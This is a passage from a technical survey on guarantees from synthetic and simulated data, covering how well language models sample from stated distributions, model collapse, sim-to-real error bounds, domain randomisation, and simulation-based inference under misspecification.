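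Stating the desired probabilities moved the model further from them. For a choice that should have come out 70 to 30, the model's odds in favour of its first choice were about 670 to 1 without the instruction and about 2.5 million to 1 with it. Raising the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities, could not fix this. For a choice among five options, getting the right ratio between the top two would have required a temperature of at least 56, and the maximum was 2.

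Language models come closer to a requested distribution when they write many numbers in one answer than when each number comes from a separate request. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) compares the two methods on 11 models and a range of standard distributions. With many numbers in one answer, the best model passed a statistical test on 40% of the distributions and the median model on 7%. With separate requests, 10 of the 11 models passed on none. For the uniform distribution, the numbers from separate requests were about 15 times as far from the target as those written in one answer.

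The likely reason is that a model writing a list generates each item conditional on the earlier ones, so it can avoid values already used. This also makes the items dependent. Suppose a model asked for 35 coin tosses always writes 17 or 18 heads. Independent fair tosses would give that split only about 26% of the time. Such a list is balanced like a Latin hypercube sample, so the usual error formulas do not apply.

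*UnpredictaBench* (2026) limits each list of samples to 35 items, because models skipped numbers or stopped early on longer lists, and merges several lists to get 100 samples. Asking for lists helped one model at both list lengths tried, while a much smaller model did worse, particularly with 35 items. In *Do LLMs Play Dice?* (2024), writing 100 items at once usually worked as well as or better than producing them one by one in the same conversation, but most sequences from both methods failed to match the target.

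As with the street scenes, a rigorous bound can treat each list as one independent sample if the lists come from separate conversations. With 100 lists of 35 items, Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of 0.14 at 95% confidence. Treating all 3,500 items as independent would give 0.02.

Training can reduce the mismatch between a model's stated distribution and the distribution of its samples. *Sample What You Say* (2026) reports a median improvement of 0.18 in total variation on 100 targets from families of distributions that were not in the training data. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The prompts listed the possible outcomes, which might have made the task too easy, but about three quarters of the improvement remained without the list.

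### Training on a model's own output

When each generator is trained on samples from the previous one, errors build up. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained this way gradually lose information about the real distribution, an effect they called model collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) reports that experiments have shown it in variational autoencoders (a type of image generator), mixtures of Gaussians, and language models. Abdel-Azim and colleagues describe the symptoms as a loss of diversity and a distorted representation of rare cases.

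The fitted Gaussian shows how this happens even when every sample is i.i.d. given the model that produced it. In round 1 we fit the mean to 1,000 real values. In each later round we draw 1,000 values from the latest Gaussian, discard the old data and fit the mean again. Each round adds a new random error with variance σ²/1000, so after t rounds the variance of the fitted mean is tσ²/1000. Its standard error grows from 0.03σ after the first round to 0.32σ after the hundredth. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats recursive training in general as a random walk like this one, and adds that bias in the fitting method speeds up the collapse.

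Rare outcomes disappear in a similar way. A word that makes up one in a thousand has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. If the next model copies the frequencies in its sample, the word never returns. Repeating this process enough times leaves a single word, which *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls total collapse. Collapse is slow with samples of 1,000. Starting from two equally common words, the expected chance that two random words differ takes about 700 rounds to halve.

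The result changes if the old data stay in the training set. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse no longer occurs when synthetic data accumulate alongside the real data instead of replacing them. The Gaussian example shows why. In round t, the 1,000 new values are only one part in t of the pool, so their random error moves the fitted mean by only 1/t as much. The variance after t rounds is

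(σ²/1000) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²),

which never exceeds 1.65 × σ²/1000. After 100 rounds the standard error is 0.04σ, compared with 0.32σ when each round replaces the data. A rare word that occurs even once in the real data also stays in the pool for good.

Accumulation limits the damage but does not make the synthetic data useful. In the example, a model fitted only to the original 1,000 values has a smaller error than any later one. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* cites a similar finding by Kazdan and colleagues, whose final model did worse than one trained only on real data. Making each synthetic sample larger than the last can also limit the damage. If the sample size doubles every round, the variance in the example never exceeds twice its starting value, even if each round discards the old data.

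In practice, new real data also keep arriving. The experiments in *ForTIFAI* (2025) imitate this by adding real data at each of six stages, while the real share of the training set falls from 100% to 15%. In the Gaussian example, adding 1,000 new real values along with the synthetic ones in every round makes the error shrink towards zero, though more slowly than it would with the real values alone.

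People also use "model collapse" to mean different things, which makes findings hard to compare. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* distinguishes test error that grows without limit, outputs of only a few kinds, outputs that become uniform, and the amplification of flaws from earlier models. Its claim that accumulation prevents collapse refers to the growing test error, so it does not rule out the other three.

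## What does a guarantee on simulated data say about the real system?

A guarantee on simulated data bounds a model's risk on new simulated cases, but by itself it does not bound the risk on real ones. This is true even if the simulated samples are perfectly i.i.d., because the real system's distribution may differ from the simulator's. To bound the real risk, we also need either a limit on how much the two distributions differ or some real data.

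### The total variation bound

If a model's loss always lies between 0 and 1, its real risk exceeds its simulated risk by at most the total variation distance between the real and simulated distributions. That distance is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any event. Both distributions are over inputs paired with their correct answers.

1. The expected value of Z is the average, over all levels t from 0 to 1, of the probability that Z is greater than t.
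2. For each t, "Z is greater than t" is an event, so its probability under P exceeds its probability under Q by at most D.
3. Averaging over t gives R_P(h) ≤ R_Q(h) + D.

Suppose a robot drops the object in 1% of a million independent simulated runs. With 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality puts its simulated error rate within 0.14 percentage points of 1%. If D is 0.08, the real error rate could still be about 9%, for example if 8% of real objects are glass, the simulator contains no glass, and the robot always drops glass objects. A billion runs would shrink the margin from 0.14 points to 0.004, but the roughly 8-point gap between the simulated and real error rates would remain.

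A thousand independent real trials determine the real error rate to within 4.3 points, however inaccurate the simulator is. That margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose for rare errors. If the robot failed in ten of the thousand trials, an exact binomial interval would run from 0.5% to 1.8%. So the million simulated runs are more informative than the thousand real trials only if someone can show that D is well below 0.04.

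Claims about rare failures need a much more accurate simulator. For example, a million simulated runs without a failure give an upper limit of about 3 in a million on the simulator's failure rate. If D is only 0.001, the limit for the real system rises to about 1,003 in a million.

We also cannot measure D by comparing samples. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) point out in *A theory of learning from different domains* that finite samples from arbitrary distributions do not allow an accurate estimate. Suppose a simulator picks uniformly from a trillion values, while the real system picks uniformly from a randomly chosen half of them, unknown to us. D is 1/2, but a thousand samples from each source would almost certainly all be different, and we then could not detect the difference between the sources.

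### Small errors over many steps

The distance between real and simulated data can grow when a simulator runs for many steps. Suppose that at every step, given the same current state, the real and simulated distributions of the next state are within 0.001 of each other in total variation. If both systems start in the same state, we can run them side by side so that, as long as they have agreed so far, they move to the same next state with probability at least 0.999. Over 1,000 steps, they agree throughout with probability at least 0.999^1000, or about 0.37, so the total variation distance between complete runs is at most about 0.63.

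Some systems reach this limit. Suppose a real wheel slips with probability 0.001 at each step and the simulated wheel never slips. Over 1,000 steps, 63% of real runs include at least one slip. A robot that falls over at the first slip could therefore succeed in every simulated run and fail in 63% of real runs.

Another mismatch of the same size per step can do much less harm. Suppose each state depends on the previous one plus Gaussian noise, and the simulator's prediction is always off by 0.25% of the noise's standard deviation. The distance per step is again 0.001, but the noise largely hides such a small shift, and after 1,000 steps the distance between complete runs is only about 0.03. A guarantee based only on a limit on the error per step may therefore be far too pessimistic, and improving it requires knowing what kind of error the simulator makes.

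In reinforcement learning, the mismatch also affects which behaviour the program learns. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) states a classical result for this case, the simulation lemma. A robot can earn a reward of up to 1 at each of H steps, and ε is the largest distance between the real and simulated next-state distributions for any state and action. The policy (the rule for choosing actions) that is best in the simulator then earns at most 2H²ε less in reality than the best real policy. With 1,000 steps and ε = 0.001, this bound is 2,000, twice the most that any policy can earn. For the lemma to guarantee a loss of at most 10% of the maximum reward, ε must be no more than 0.00005.

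Practice on the real system can make up for some of this mismatch, depending on what the robot practises. Wagenmaker and colleagues construct cases where a robot starts from the simulator's best policy and adds random actions, and the number of real episodes it needs to get its loss below ε/32 grows like 2^H. They propose using the simulator to learn policies that explore widely, then learning the task from the data those policies collect in reality. Under their conditions, which include a limit on ε, the number of real episodes grows only polynomially with H, and the final loss can be made as small as desired. In a test where a robot arm had to push a puck, their method solved the task in all six real trials, while the policy transferred directly from the simulator solved it in none.

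### Counting only the differences that a model class can detect

Total variation counts every difference between two distributions, including ones that don't affect the models in use. Suppose simulated homework grades are whole numbers from 0 to 100, all equally likely, while real grades are uniformly distributed over all numbers between 0 and 100, including fractions. A real grade is almost never a whole number, so D is 1 and the bound is useless, even though the simulated grades are nearly perfect for testing a threshold.

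Ben-David and colleagues replace D with a distance d that depends on the hypothesis class. Any two models in the class disagree on some fraction of real inputs and some fraction of simulated ones, and d is the largest difference between these two fractions over all pairs of models. Two thresholds disagree only about students whose grades fall between them, so for thresholds d is the largest difference between the real and simulated probabilities of an interval of grades. In the example, d is 0.02.

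Their bound is

real risk of h ≤ simulated risk of h + d + λ,

where λ is the smallest sum of real and simulated risk that any single model in the class achieves. Let h* be that model.

1. Whenever h is wrong about a real case, either h* is wrong too or the two models disagree. So the real risk of h is at most the real risk of h* plus the probability that they disagree on a real case.
2. By the definition of d, that probability is at most d plus the probability that they disagree on a simulated case.
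3. If they disagree on a simulated case, one of them is wrong. So the probability of this is at most the sum of their simulated risks.

Adding these up gives the bound, because the two risks of h* sum to λ.

In the grades example, suppose that students pass the simulated exam with grades above 50 and the real one with grades above 60. The lowest combined error that any threshold can have, λ, is about 0.1. A threshold of 50 makes no mistakes in the simulator and misclassifies about 10% of real students, which is below the bound of 12%.

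Unlike D, the distance d can be estimated without knowing the correct answers for real inputs. One can train a classifier to tell real inputs from simulated ones, and the better it does, the larger the estimated distance. But the theorem adds a wide margin to the bound to allow for error in this estimate. For thresholds, the margin is 0.55 with 1,000 inputs from each source and 0.07 with 100,000.

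λ depends on the correct answers, so it can't be computed from real inputs alone. The bound is still in use, and the survey *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (2025) describes λ as an error that no model in the class can eliminate.

The person running a simulator has some influence over λ. Acuna, Philion and Fidler (2021), in *Towards Optimal Strategies for Training Self-Driving Perception Models in Simulation*, used a bound of this type to decide how to generate scenes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The task was to mark nearby vehicles on a map seen from above, and the real test data came from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. Standard methods place vehicles according to the layout of the road. Acuna and colleagues instead placed most of them close to the car's line of travel, ahead or behind, which required no real labels. The Jensen-Shannon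 divergence between the simulated and real vehicle maps, a measure of how much two distributions differ, fell from 0.0014 to 0.00057.

Acuna and colleagues then trained the network to represent real and simulated scenes in ways that were hard to tell apart. This can make predictions worse if the answers occur at different rates in the two sources. Suppose 50% of simulated students and 90% of real ones pass, and a network gives both groups the same distribution of representations. Any rule that uses these representations predicts "pass" equally often in both groups, so its error rates on the two groups must add up to at least 0.4. This is why they matched the vehicle positions before matching the representations.

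### Randomising the simulator

Domain randomisation is a common way to train a robot in simulation when the real system's physical properties are uncertain. Before each training episode, the program draws new values for parameters such as friction, mass and sensor noise. The episodes are i.i.d. draws from a mixture of simulators, so a guarantee for the mixture is about average performance across those simulators.

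If the mixture includes the real system, the average risk over the mixture limits the real risk. Suppose there are 20 equally likely levels of friction, one of them the real one, and the robot's average failure rate is 1%. The real level has one twentieth of the weight in the average, so the real failure rate is at most 20%. This limit is more useful when failures are rare. If the average rate is at most 3 in a million, the real rate is at most 60 in a million. With three unknown properties at 20 levels each, the factor rises from 20 to 8,000, and the limit on the real rate rises to 2.4%.

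Real data can narrow the range. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyse a method that does this using a fixed set of recordings from the real system.

1. Record real transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state.
2. Find the Gaussian distribution over simulator parameters that makes these transitions most probable.
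3. Train the policy on simulators drawn from that distribution.

They prove that, as the number of transitions grows, the centre of the fitted distribution converges to the true parameters and its spread shrinks to zero. The basic theorem gives convergence in probability, and a further smoothness condition gives almost sure convergence. The theorems assume the following.

- The real system is one of the simulators in the family.
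- The recorded transitions are i.i.d. Successive steps of one run are not, but Fickinger and colleagues also describe a relaxed version for stationary, ergodic data.
- The parameters lie within a known bounded range.
- Every recorded transition has at least some minimum probability under every distribution that the method considers.
- Only the true parameters reproduce the real transitions. Recordings of a robot that stands still would violate this, because they contain no information about how its wheels slide.

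The first assumption is the most doubtful. If a real joint has slack that no simulator in the family includes, the procedure still returns a fitted distribution, but the theorems do not bound the resulting loss. Convergence also does not bound the error for a particular number of transitions.

For randomisation without real data, Fickinger and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Chen and colleagues. With M clearly distinguishable simulators, one of them exact, the loss in reward over H steps is of order M³ log(MH). For ten simulators and 1,000 steps this is about 9,000, which is more than the maximum possible reward. Over a million steps it is about 16,000, or 1.6% of the maximum. The robot loses reward mostly while working out which simulator matches its surroundings, and this loss matters less in a long run.

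Another option is to randomise over several physics simulators. *PolySim* (2025) proves that a mixture has a smaller gap to reality than any single simulator, assuming that reality is closer to some mixture of them than to any one. The result depends heavily on this assumption, which fails if all the simulators make the same mistake.

### Correcting the simulator with real trials

A small number of real trials can correct a simulator's average error without any assumption about how accurate it is. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run some cases both in reality and in simulation, with the same object in the same position, and many more in simulation only. Their simplest estimate of the real success rate is

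average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of 10,000 simulated cases. On 60 cases run both in simulation and in reality, it succeeds 51 times in simulation and 45 times in reality. The real success rate on those cases is 10 percentage points lower, so the estimate for the real system is 90% − 10% = 80%. The real trials alone would give 75%, but the robot succeeded in only 85% of the same 60 cases in simulation, compared with 90% overall, which indicates that they were harder than usual.

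This estimate is unbiased no matter how wrong the simulator is, but it is more precise than the real trials alone only if the real and simulated scores are sufficiently correlated. When simulated runs are plentiful, its variance is the variance of the difference between paired scores, divided by the number of pairs. If both scores have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the difference has variance 2(1 − ρ)σ², which is smaller than σ² only when ρ is above 0.5.

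The experiments fit this calculation. Badithela and colleagues tested policies that pick up household objects, using 60 pairs and 90% confidence intervals. For a policy trained on a single task, the correlation was 0.72, and 700 extra simulated cases narrowed the interval from 0.187 to 0.16. The method needed over 25% fewer real trials than would otherwise be required for an interval that narrow. For π₀, a general-purpose robot model, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%. With a different set of starting positions, the correlation was about −0.05 and simulation did not help. Even when the correlation was good, adding more simulated cases eventually stopped helping, because the uncertainty from the 60 paired differences remained.

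The guarantee requires the extra simulated cases to come from the same distribution as the real ones. In the experiments, the real objects were mostly toy kitchen items. The extra simulated objects came from a public repository, and the researchers removed unsuitable kinds of object. The requirement therefore holds only approximately.

*Sim2Val* (2025) applied a related method, control variates, to an autonomous driving system. At intersections, it paired 138 real episodes with reconstructions in a simulator and added 781 simulated episodes. On curved roads, it paired 75 and added 423. The variance of the estimates fell by up to 82.9%. Badithela and colleagues warn that the intervals from such a method are not guaranteed for small samples, because the method estimates a variance from a few pairs. In their tests, adding simulations could reduce the share of intervals that contained the true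 value. *X4Val* (2026) removes the need for pairs by training a network to stand in for the missing simulated results.

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulators to help construct a confidence interval for the real failure rate, and errors in the simulators cannot make that interval invalid. The method works like the betting test for exchangeability. For each possible failure rate μ, a bettor bets on real trials at odds that would be fair if μ were the true rate, and the method excludes μ if a stake of 1 grows to 20. The simulators only influence how the bettor bets.

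To test a failure rate of μ = 0.5 when the simulators predict that the robot hardly ever fails, the bettor can choose a bet that multiplies the stake by 1.9 after a success and by 0.1 after a failure. This bet is fair if the true failure rate is 50%. Five successes in a row multiply the stake by 24.8 and rule out that rate. If the simulators wrongly predict constant failure, the bettor makes the opposite bet and loses 90% of the stake on the first success. The method then fails to exclude 50%, so the interval stays too wide, but it still contains the true rate with the stated probability.

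In tests on artificial data and three kinds of robot, the intervals were on average 51.6% narrower than those of nine other methods. With at most ten real trials, the reduction was only 10%. As expected, the intervals were less precise when the simulators were bad. With a deliberately biased set of simulators, the average reduction was 22.9%, and it varied widely.

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) deals with replacing a policy that already works safely with one trained in simulation, on robots that are too dangerous to test directly. The method estimates the new policy's real cost from recordings of the old one, weighting each recorded step by how much more or less likely the new policy would have been than the old one to take the actions that led to it. The simulator's accuracy does not affect the guarantee, but it does affect how much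 real data a policy needs to pass.

The method requires both policies to choose actions at random with known probabilities, and the new policy must stay close to the old one. If the new policy is 1% more likely to choose each action in a recording of 1,000 steps, the weight at the end is about 21,000. Tangri and Calliess therefore cap the weights. If the cap takes effect, the estimated cost can be too low, which is the dangerous direction. The new policy also must not be trained on the current recordings. For an unlimited series of updates, the simplest version gives successive tests 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on of the permitted failure probability, and these shares add up to 1.

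Some work on simulation gaps compares a model only with a simulator, not with the real system. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap's *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) compares a simple mathematical model of a small wheeled robot with Gazebo, a detailed simulator. From 1,000 simulated outcomes for each tested state and action, they estimate how far the two can differ on average, and design a controller that tolerates the difference. An earlier controller that ignored randomness in Gazebo collided with obstacles in 44 of 1,000 runs, while the new one had no collisions in 1,000. However, the formal guarantee of 95.95% covers the average path, and an individual run can stray from it. The guarantee applies to the real robot only if Gazebo is close to reality. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that it is, and leave measuring the gap with real data to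 future work.

### Generated environments as a starting point

PAC-Bayes theory is a branch of learning theory that gives guarantees for a probability distribution over models. The learner fixes a distribution P₀, called the prior, before seeing the data, and afterwards chooses another, P. Agarwal, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning*, use generated environments to build the prior and real ones to choose P. For N independent real environments and a cost between 0 and 1, the expected cost in new environments is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

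(√(C + R) + √R)², where R = (KL(P ‖ P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N).

Here C is the average cost in the N environments. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL measures how far the learner has moved from the prior.

1. Generate 50 sets of 50 artificial environments, and train one policy on each set.
2. Let the prior give each of the 50 policies a weight of 1/50.
3. Choose new weights that make the bound as small as possible on the real environments.

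The divergence is at most ln 50, or about 3.9, which it reaches when all the weight goes to one policy. The real environments are used only to choose among 50 finished policies, even though the networks may have thousands of parameters. A poor generator leads to poor policies and a high C, but the bound remains valid.

In one experiment, a simulated drone flew between obstacles. With 980 environments and 99% confidence, the bound on its cost was 20.9%, while the true cost was 13.8%. An earlier method, which had to set aside some of the same environments to build its prior, had a bound of 29.8% and a true cost of 19.7%. The "real" environments each had 23 obstacles, but the best bounds came from a generator that placed 30. A generator that makes environments harder than the real ones can therefore be more useful than an accurate one.

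In the other experiment, a robot arm learned to grasp mugs. The generator made hollow cylinders, and the N environments were 500 digital models of mugs. The bound guaranteed a success rate of at least 94.6%. On hardware, the arm succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts. Agarwal and colleagues say this validates the bound, but that claim is too strong. The attempts involved only ten mugs, each tried three times, and even if they were independent, 29 successes in 30 would be compatible with any success rate from 83% to 99.9%. The bound concerns simulated grasps of new digital mugs, because all the training environments were simulated. Using real environments would extend the bound to the real world, provided that they were independent draws from the environments the robot will meet.

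### When no parameter setting matches reality

Simulation-based inference estimates a simulator's parameters from an observation, but it can give the wrong parameters even when the simulator predicts the data well. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) calls a simulator misspecified if no parameter value reproduces the real distribution, and warns that successful training then does not guarantee an accurate posterior. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) lists three kinds of mismatch. The simulator may lack the real mechanism, the prior may give too little weight to the right parameters, or the observation may lie outside everything the simulator produced during training.

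Suppose the ball-throwing program leaves out air resistance. Given a real throw of 13 metres, a network trained on the program's output still returns a posterior, but it describes the angles that would produce 13 metres in a vacuum. Testing the network on new simulated pairs would not reveal the error, because those pairs leave out air resistance too.

A simulator can fit the real data perfectly and still give the wrong parameter value. In an example from *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025), real measurements vary around a quantity θ with standard deviation σ, while the simulator adds a constant offset to every measurement. The standard definition does not count this simulator as misspecified, because a parameter value that is too low by the offset reproduces the real data. Comparing these measurements with simulated ones therefore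 cannot reveal the error.

More measurements of the same object make the problem worse. If the offset is 0.5σ and the prior is nearly flat, a nominal 95% interval from one measurement contains the true θ about 92% of the time. With 100 measurements, the interval is a tenth as wide but its centre is still off by 0.5σ on average, so it contains the true θ about 0.1% of the time.

One remedy is to collect real cases whose parameters are known from another source, such as throws filmed from the side to measure the angle. With 25 such cases, each measured once, we could estimate the offset with a standard error of 0.2σ. That error would remain in any later estimate of θ, however many uncalibrated measurements we used.

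Real measurements without known parameters are easier to get, and *Information-Preserving Domain Transfer with Unlabeled Data in Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) uses them, but they may not reveal why real data differ from simulated data. If real measurements of many objects average 0.5σ less than the simulator predicts, the simulator may have an offset, or the real objects may have lower values of θ than the prior assumes. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference* notes that the gap between the observed and simulated distributions does not by itself determine whether a correction is possible. The paper assumes that the parameters keep their physical meaning and that some unmodelled corruption of the data explains the gap, then learns a model of that corruption.

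*Scalable Diffusion SBI for Compositional Inference under Simulator Misspecification* (2026) cites several remedies but finds a lack of methods that turn better predictions into better posteriors. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* concludes that no method fully solves the problem of simulators with the wrong structure. One of its examples is a coastal flood simulator that is calibrated on past storms and may underestimate extreme winds or several kinds of flooding at once.
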